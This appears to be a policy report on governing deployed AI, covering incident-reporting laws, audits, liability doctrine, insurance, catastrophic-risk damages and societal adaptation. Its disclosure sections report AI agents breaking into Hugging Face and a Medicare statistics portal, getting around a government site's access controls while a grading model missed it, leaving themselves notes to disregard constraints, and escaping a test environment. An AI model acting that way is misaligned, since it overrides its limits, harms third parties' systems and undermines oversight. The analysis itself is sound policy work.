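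California requires large developers to tell state authorities about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and Illinois requires their safety plans to cover those risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff of the California Legislature described that state's law, SB 53, as "a very light-touch approach". Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

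The biggest gap is that none of the three laws imposes duties on deployers unless they also train frontier models. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, but only a handful of companies train such models. The laws require no reports from a bank whose AI agent wrongly refuses loans, or from a small company that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model.

Other laws fill part of the gap. American hospitals must report deaths linked to medical devices, including AI-enabled ones, to the manufacturer and the FDA within ten working days. But much hospital software isn't legally a device, and staff have to suspect the software before they can report it. They may not suspect a tool that gave no alert before a patient with sepsis died, because the death looks like many others.

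### What would an auditor check?

Reports depend on what a company notices and admits, but an auditor can inspect the company directly. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), lawyers at Cooley see this as a shift from describing safety procedures to proving that they work.

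The auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements for the company's safety framework, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The company writes that framework itself, and a modest one is easier to satisfy than an ambitious one. The company also picks and pays the auditor, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the 1838 law. Publishing the framework and the audit offers some protection because other experts can criticise a weak framework or a lenient audit, but an annual audit will still miss most of what happens between audits.

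Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

Public auditors have more power because they can examine a system without being invited. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, examined an AI model that the federal health department uses to look for fraud in medical claims. In 2024–25 the department identified 3,779 cases of fraud and non-compliance in the main benefits scheme. The model had helped find 8 potential cases, worth an estimated A$5.2 million. A department may have little reason to publish such a figure itself.

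### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are the best public evidence on what reporting can do. In July the company said that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had seen about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the wiki but had not told the public. It said it considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for such reports, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

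OpenAI then wrote a standard for itself and published six reports on 16 September, all about behaviour during training or evaluation. One report describes a model in training that left itself notes on 27 occasions to disregard its constraints. The scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. That seems right for most of them under the definitions in SB 53, since nobody was hurt.

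By 16 October the list had 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second model was grading the agent's work and didn't consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. Such a lapse can do lasting damage because the grades given in training influence which behaviour a model repeats. OpenAI responded by cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving the grading and extending its monitoring to all such runs.

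The Medicare breach has the most detailed timeline because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and messages in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

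| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
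| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

Reporting deadlines run from the day a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI learned of this one on 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have brought the email forward by 26 days, and a 15-day rule by 14 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Catching the breach in June would have required better monitoring.

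The government was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. An earlier audit had judged the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", Information Age reported at the time, and the agency had agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it.

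Monitoring by deployers would have missed this breach. Services Australia had not adopted the agent and had no logs of its reasoning. It had only an unexplained file on a server.

Because of the disclosures, the agency could close the hole, other developers could check their own agents for the same behaviour, and OpenAI changed how it trains its models. The 19 cases can't be used to work out how often such incidents happen. OpenAI found many of them because it started looking, so a longer list next year could mean worse agents or better monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic also had models escape a test environment, and that both companies later found their incidents had gone further than they first said, so early reports can be incomplete even when a company makes them in good faith.

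Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it quickly of incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. Officials are to consider reporting deadlines, but the recommendations contain no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents.

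## Who pays when an AI system in use causes harm?

If monitoring shows that an AI tool injured a patient, liability law decides who pays. It also gives hospitals and developers that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. This works even for uses of AI that nobody foresaw, which is an advantage when the technology reaches each sector at a different time. The drawback is that courts work out the details case by case, after people have been hurt.

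### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. A hospital that ignored repeated warnings about its software would probably be negligent, but one that made all the checks a careful hospital would make would not be, even if a patient died. Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

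Product liability covers harm from defective products and combines elements of strict liability and negligence. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer pays, however good its quality control. For design defects, American courts generally ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. The second test is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care, as in negligence. Most complaints about an AI model concern its design, because every copy is the same, so strict product liability may be less strict for AI than its name suggests.

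### The Hand test

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of reasonable care in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. In Hand's view, the owner should have kept someone on board if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. If the precaution prevents only some accidents, P is how much it lowers that probability.

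Suppose a hospital uses software that sets drug doses for 20,000 patients a year. A pharmacist could check the doses for $6 per patient, or $120,000 a year, and would catch half of the serious errors. Each serious error that reaches a patient does $1 million of harm. Whether the hospital has to pay for the check depends on how often the software makes serious errors.

| Serious errors by the software | Errors a year | Harm the check prevents a year | Does reasonable care require the check? |
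|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 patients | 2 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | $200,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | $100,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | $10,000 | No |

The check costs more than it saves if the rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 83,000. After a year and 20,000 cases without a serious error, the hospital still can't tell whether the rate is that low. By the rule of three, those cases show only that it is probably below about 1 in 6,700. The hospital would need 250,000 cases without a serious error to show that the check costs more than it saves, which would take twelve and a half years unless it pooled its records with other hospitals.

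The benefit of the check is uncertain too. If the pharmacist caught only a fifth of the errors, about as many as inexperienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, the line would move to about 1 in 33,000. Judges and jurors also see the case only after someone has been hurt, which makes the accident seem more likely than it did beforehand. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, three quarters of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify a precaution, but most of those who judged it after a flood thought skipping the precaution was negligent.

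### How courts settle on a standard

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. They often look at custom, meaning what other firms in the same business do, but there is little custom to look at when few hospitals use a tool. Custom isn't decisive either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court held the owners liable because radios were cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

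The same reasoning could one day make a hospital negligent for not using AI. The standard of care could therefore reverse during a long diffusion, with courts first asking whether early adopters were careless to rely on a tool and later whether the remaining hospitals were careless not to use it.

Judges have reason not to fix such standards early. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver at a railway crossing who couldn't be sure whether a train was coming should stop and, if necessary, get out and look. The court abandoned this rule seven years later because getting out could be useless, or even more dangerous than driving on.

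Courts need many cases to develop a better rule, and few injuries lead to lawsuits. Russell Localio and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. Many lawsuits end in a settlement, which sets no precedent. Patients harmed by AI may be even less likely to sue, because they may not know that software played a part in their care. Slow diffusion gives courts more years to set a standard before most hospitals adopt a tool, but fewer cases each year to base it on.

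### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether or not the software is part of a device. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

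A patient who has never seen a language model's logs would struggle to prove that the model was defective. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. For AI, the disclosure rule may help victims more than no longer having to prove fault, because developers hold so much of the evidence.

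A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For software that the company can still update, the relevant period lasts as long as the product is under its control. A developer therefore can't use this defence for a fault that was unknown at release if researchers published it a year later, while the developer still controlled the product. But researchers still understand many AI model failures poorly, so the defence could cover some serious ones. Member states may exclude it for particular kinds of product.

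The injured person can claim the full amount from the company that made the product or from the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside a medical chatbot, and no contract can remove that right. A hospital that only uses the chatbot isn't liable under the Directive, although national negligence law still applies to it. The hospital could become liable as a manufacturer if it changed the product in a way that the maker had not foreseen and that created new risks. Training a sepsis tool on its own patients' data, as Epic advised, would probably not count as such a change, because the developer planned for it.

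The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people don't use only for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear any losses that its AI agent causes (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and the Directive won't change that. Most products already on sale stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

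The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill part of this gap. It would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims by people whom hiring software had unlawfully rejected. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it back in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act does set duties and fines, but it gives injured people no right to compensation.

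### American law and its leading cases

Congress has considered both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish details of how the systems work. Congress has passed neither bill, so plaintiffs rely on state law and on older federal statutes, mainly those against discrimination.

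| Case | Whom the plaintiffs sued | Main claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | Passenger won, February 2024 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Developer | Discrimination in hiring | Hearing on group claims due 9 March 2027 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Developer, its founders and Google | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death | Parties agreed to settle, January 2026 |
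| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Developer | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death | Before trial, grouped with similar cases |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Filed 14 October 2026 |

Only the Canadian case has produced a final decision. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning was easy because the airline would clearly have been responsible for the same mistake on an ordinary web page.

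The issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a developer can be liable for a customer's decision. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court on 10 November to break up this group and to refuse a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer turns them on and configures them.

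Workday, a developer, is using the observation that harm depends on the setting in its defence. If each employer's configuration matters, the applicants may have too little in common to sue together. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that breaking up the group would leave 15,000 individual suits, and few people could afford to bring one over a single rejection. The March hearing, four years after Mobley first sued, concerns who may sue together, not whether the software discriminates. Employers also face claims, and Mills reports that a Connecticut law has barred them since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

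In the chatbot cases, courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following long conversations with a Character.AI companion. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) describes. The ruling was preliminary, and no higher court will review it because the case settled. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), American courts are moving from asking whether software in general is a product to asking whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a safety mechanism.

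The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI has blamed his death on misuse of the product. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August the judge in San Francisco was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more suits followed in October, and plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to join the group.

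The eight attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, in breach of state consumer protection laws (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). For that charge, they don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida made similar claims in June, and Texas followed the eight states later in October. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

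Lawsuits by states can involve far more money than individual claims. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers from social media (BNN Bloomberg, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). State suits can also change products sooner than a series of individual trials could, but a settlement doesn't establish what reasonable care with a chatbot would have been.

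### Developer, deployer, user and agent

Several parties often contribute to one injury. Suppose a start-up switches off a safety filter, the model gives a dangerous answer, and a patient who follows it suffers $1 million of harm. A court finds the model's developer 60% at fault and the start-up, which is now bankrupt, 40%. In American states that make each defendant pay only its own share, the patient gets $600,000. Under the EU's rules, if both companies are liable for the defect, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from the developer. That gives the developer a reason to be careful about which start-ups it supplies.

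The user may also be the one who causes the harm. A lawsuit against OpenAI blames ChatGPT for encouraging the man who carried out the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Negligence law often excuses a defendant who couldn't reasonably foresee what somebody else would do. How much a chatbot developer can foresee depends partly on how closely it monitors conversations, so a rule that punished companies only for dangers they noticed would give them a reason not to monitor.

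Autonomous agents make foreseeability even harder to judge, because an agent may do things that neither its developer nor its user asked for. Courts could treat agents somewhat like employees. An employer generally pays for an employee's negligence at work, even if it chose the employee carefully. Under this approach, a bank would have to pay if its AI agent made an error that would be negligent in a human loan officer, and courts could use the standard of care they already have for loan officers. The analogy is less useful when an agent does something no human employee in that job would do. Employers can often avoid liability for acts unrelated to an employee's work, so a bank whose agent broke into another company's server could argue that the break-in was unrelated to the agent's work.

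Some agents cause harm before anyone sells them, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare breach. The EU's directive exempts a manufacturer that never placed a product on the market or put it into service, so it might not cover a similar breach during testing in Europe. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Iowa's lawsuit includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so a court may get to consider liability for testing sooner.

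### Insurers as private regulators

Companies usually buy insurance against liability, and an insurer that has to pay for accidents may try to prevent them, as boiler and fire insurers once did. It can charge careless customers more, require them to take precautions or refuse to cover them. For example, an insurer could require hundreds of hospitals at once to have a pharmacist check the doses that software sets, before any court had ruled on the matter.

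Some insurers have begun by excluding harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. One version excludes injury and property damage, while another excludes only harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of management and professional cover. Because these clauses are optional, their existence doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

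A hospital without insurance cover for harm caused by AI has more reason to use an AI tool carefully or not at all, so insurance exclusions could slow diffusion. They could also leave victims with nobody able to compensate them. That risk is greater with a small clinic than with a large hospital group that can pay claims itself.

To price the risk, an insurer would need to know how many decisions a system makes, how often it makes harmful errors, what each error costs and which software version made the error. Public incident databases can't supply the error rate, but hospitals and developers have some of this information, and an insurer could demand it as a condition of cover.

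The insurer also needs to know which customers use the same model. Suppose it covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the clinics use one model and a single flaw would cause a claim at every clinic, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. An insurer with $100 million in reserves could safely sell the first set of policies but not the second. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

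Other insurers are selling cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies could provide the data that ordinary insurers lack, though their first customers are likely to be more careful than average.

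Insurance may regulate less than its supporters hope. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often do little to reduce their customers' risks. Precautions cost money to design and check, and once one insurer has shown that a precaution works, its competitors can copy it for free. British boiler insurers solved this by making inspection their main service. An AI insurer could do the same if developers let its inspectors test their models.

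### Harms that no company could pay for

Liability gives a company no reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, so by Hand's test it should spend up to that amount to eliminate the risk. But it can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. A developer that considered only its own liability would therefore turn down a $10 million precaution worth fifty times its cost. It is also hard to sue in advance, because courts normally require an actual or imminent injury. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful about suits to stop a catastrophe before it happens.

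Nuclear power has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American reactor operator must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a larger accident all operators contribute to a pool. Together these cover about $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to handle any damage beyond that. Victims of a moderately large accident can therefore be fairly sure of payment, but operators still have only a weak incentive to prevent damage above the limit.

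In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He argues for compulsory insurance and for strict liability for harm from advanced AI. He would also allow punitive damages when a system causes a limited harm that could easily have been far worse. A near miss that injured no one would not qualify, because there would be no lawsuit.

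The size of the award follows from the risk that ordinary damages leave out:

D = q × U / p

Here q is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, U is the part of its cost that the company could not pay, and p is the yearly chance of a near miss that reveals the danger. For the same developer, U is $4.95 trillion. If a near miss happens once every ten years on average, D is 0.0001 × $4.95 trillion / 0.1, or $4.95 billion, which costs the developer an average of $495 million a year. Adding the $5 million of ordinary expected liability restores the full $500 million.

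The calculation holds only if the near misses come from the same danger as the catastrophe and happen before it. If the yearly chance of a near miss were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the award would have to be $495 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. The scheme would not cover a catastrophe that came without warning.

Someone also has to estimate q. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance of catastrophe range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the award could be anywhere from $49.5 billion to $49.5 million. The hospital's dosing software raises the same difficulty, but here pooling data would not narrow the range, because the catastrophe has never happened. Weil can fairly reply that ordinary law in effect sets the award at zero, which is also an estimate and almost certainly too low.

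American law on punitive damages is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the near miss did $1 million of harm, Weil's award would be 4,950 times that amount. In 1993 the court did uphold a $10 million award in a case with $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the victim could have lost much more. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people who are not part of the case, which would exclude nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limits.

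Dean Ball, a critic of relying on lawsuits to govern AI, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government-licensed private bodies certify developers, who would in return be protected from liability for their customers' misuse of the models. Developers would then know their obligations in advance, whereas courts may take decades to establish them. But the plan depends on the private bodies being strict, and developers would choose among them, much as Illinois will let them choose their auditors.

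In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout pursues Weil's aim without lawsuits. He proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophic losses and charge each a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk through surveys designed to reward honest answers. Developers would owe the fee every year, whether or not a near miss occurred, so they would gain nothing by hiding one from the courts, though they could still gain by hiding the danger from the experts who set their fees.

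## How do public institutions adapt, and how fast?

The Australian government agency that received OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach needed a better procedure for checking its inbox. A stricter law or a larger fine for OpenAI would not have made the government act on the email sooner. Other public bodies need staff who can judge an AI product before buying it, contracts they can change when the product changes, and defences that work regardless of who causes the harm.

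### Reducing harm without changing the AI

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing what AI can do or who has it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, because that changes the model. They borrow this distinction from climate policy, where countries can cut emissions or prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

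They describe harm as a sequence in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation targets the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The table gives some of their examples.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
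|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media in elections | Make interference a crime | Tools that verify where a video came from | Investigate openly; in extreme cases rerun the vote |
| AI-aided attacks on infrastructure | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | AI that finds and fixes security holes | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid |
| Important decisions left to AI | Limits on automation until systems prove trustworthy | Audits and protection for whistleblowers | Remove the harmful system from its role |

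Expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a country's hospitals, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $100 million. If better policing cuts attempts to 800, staff training and stricter logins cut the success rate to 2%, and tested backups halve the damage from each success, the total falls to $16 million. Institutions can do all of this without knowing whether the criminals used AI. But if AI then makes attempts ten times as common, the total rises to $160 million, more than at the start, so institutions have to keep adapting for as long as the threat grows.

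Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation in general and don't claim that these particular measures are the best ones. They argue that control over the AI itself weakens with time. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of that. People with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also strip out its safeguards cheaply. Even a restriction that works can block good uses. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses can't help a medical student who needs to learn about them.

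The boundary between the two approaches is less clear than the definition suggests. One of the paper's nine recommendations is staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first and more users later. This isn't adaptation by the paper's definition, because it changes who has the AI, but it gives everyone else time to adapt.

Resilience usually means a society's capacity to withstand and recover from any harm. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to keep repeating three steps: identify a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure whether it worked. The last step is often the slowest. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. Some funders have taken up the idea. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, plans to make resilience its next major programme, according to Zaremba's *Resilience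 in the age of AI*.

### How much warning is there?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time lag between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

Toner is answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees about the danger but thinks such controls can't work for long. The most advanced model at any moment needs a huge computing cluster, which a government can find, but a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb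 needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough soil. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with uranium as a physical bottleneck.

If training costs fell tenfold every two years, the rate Mosaic reported, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. Institutions can have much less time than this to adapt, because a developer may publish the weights or lose control of them. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers.

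Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the public release of a dangerous capability, and Toner supports delays of months or a few years. Researchers can also lengthen it by spotting the capability sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with the early steps of making a biological weapon. Governments could use the extra time to stockpile protective equipment, pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, or help power companies improve their security.

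Some people answer that defenders will always have better AI than attackers, so they can use the newest model to defend against attackers using the previous one. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but somebody still has to build and install the defence. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of that.

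Her argument leaves open how long defences take to install. A three-year buffer is plenty if installation takes one year but of little use if it takes ten.

### Replacing the internet's encryption

Encryption is a good test of this because the defence already exists. Much internet encryption relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them, which gave cryptographers decades of warning.

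| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor publishes his method |
| December 2016 | NIST, the American standards agency, asks cryptographers for replacements |
| July 2022 | NIST picks the first four |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| November 2024 | NIST proposes discouraging some widely used older methods after 2030 and forbidding the whole vulnerable group after 2035 |
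| March 2025 | Britain's cybersecurity agency sets 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest |
| December 2026 | American agencies call for a faster move |

Writing the standards took almost eight years, and NIST's plan allowed about eleven more to install them. Part of the first delay was useful because NIST had invited researchers to attack the candidates. In 2022, two of them broke SIKE, which had survived several rounds, in about an hour on a single processor core.

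Installation is slow for more ordinary reasons. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including inside equipment it bought. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method. The new methods also take up more space. A signature under one of the main standards is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, and some small devices have no room for it.

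The switch to post-quantum encryption has been much faster where a few companies control the software. The network company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled already used this encryption. Browsers update themselves, so most of those users didn't have to do anything. A hospital scanner, by contrast, may stay in use for fifteen years, and often only its manufacturer can change its software.

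The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether a migration is too slow. An organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years an organization's data must stay secret, y is the number of years its migration to new encryption takes, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. x matters because attackers can record messages now and read them later. Suppose a clinic's messages must stay secret for 5 years, its migration takes 9, and the old encryption will last 12. Then x + y is 14, two more than z, so messages sent in the last two years before the switch will be exposed. Finishing the migration in one year would solve the problem. But if the old encryption lasts only 4 years, even a one-year migration is too slow for some messages, and nothing can protect the ones that attackers have already recorded.

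The deadlines of 2030 to 2035 rested on guesses about when a quantum computer would arrive, but in December 2026 the pressure to migrate faster came from AI. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government, which had called for a faster migration three days earlier. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

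Anthropic and OpenAI also moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are also restricting access to the cryptographic research, which is Toner's other way of lengthening a buffer. So companies with skilled engineers and a strong reason to hurry think they can do in about seven months what they had planned to do over years. They have not yet done it, and few hospitals or water companies have such engineers.

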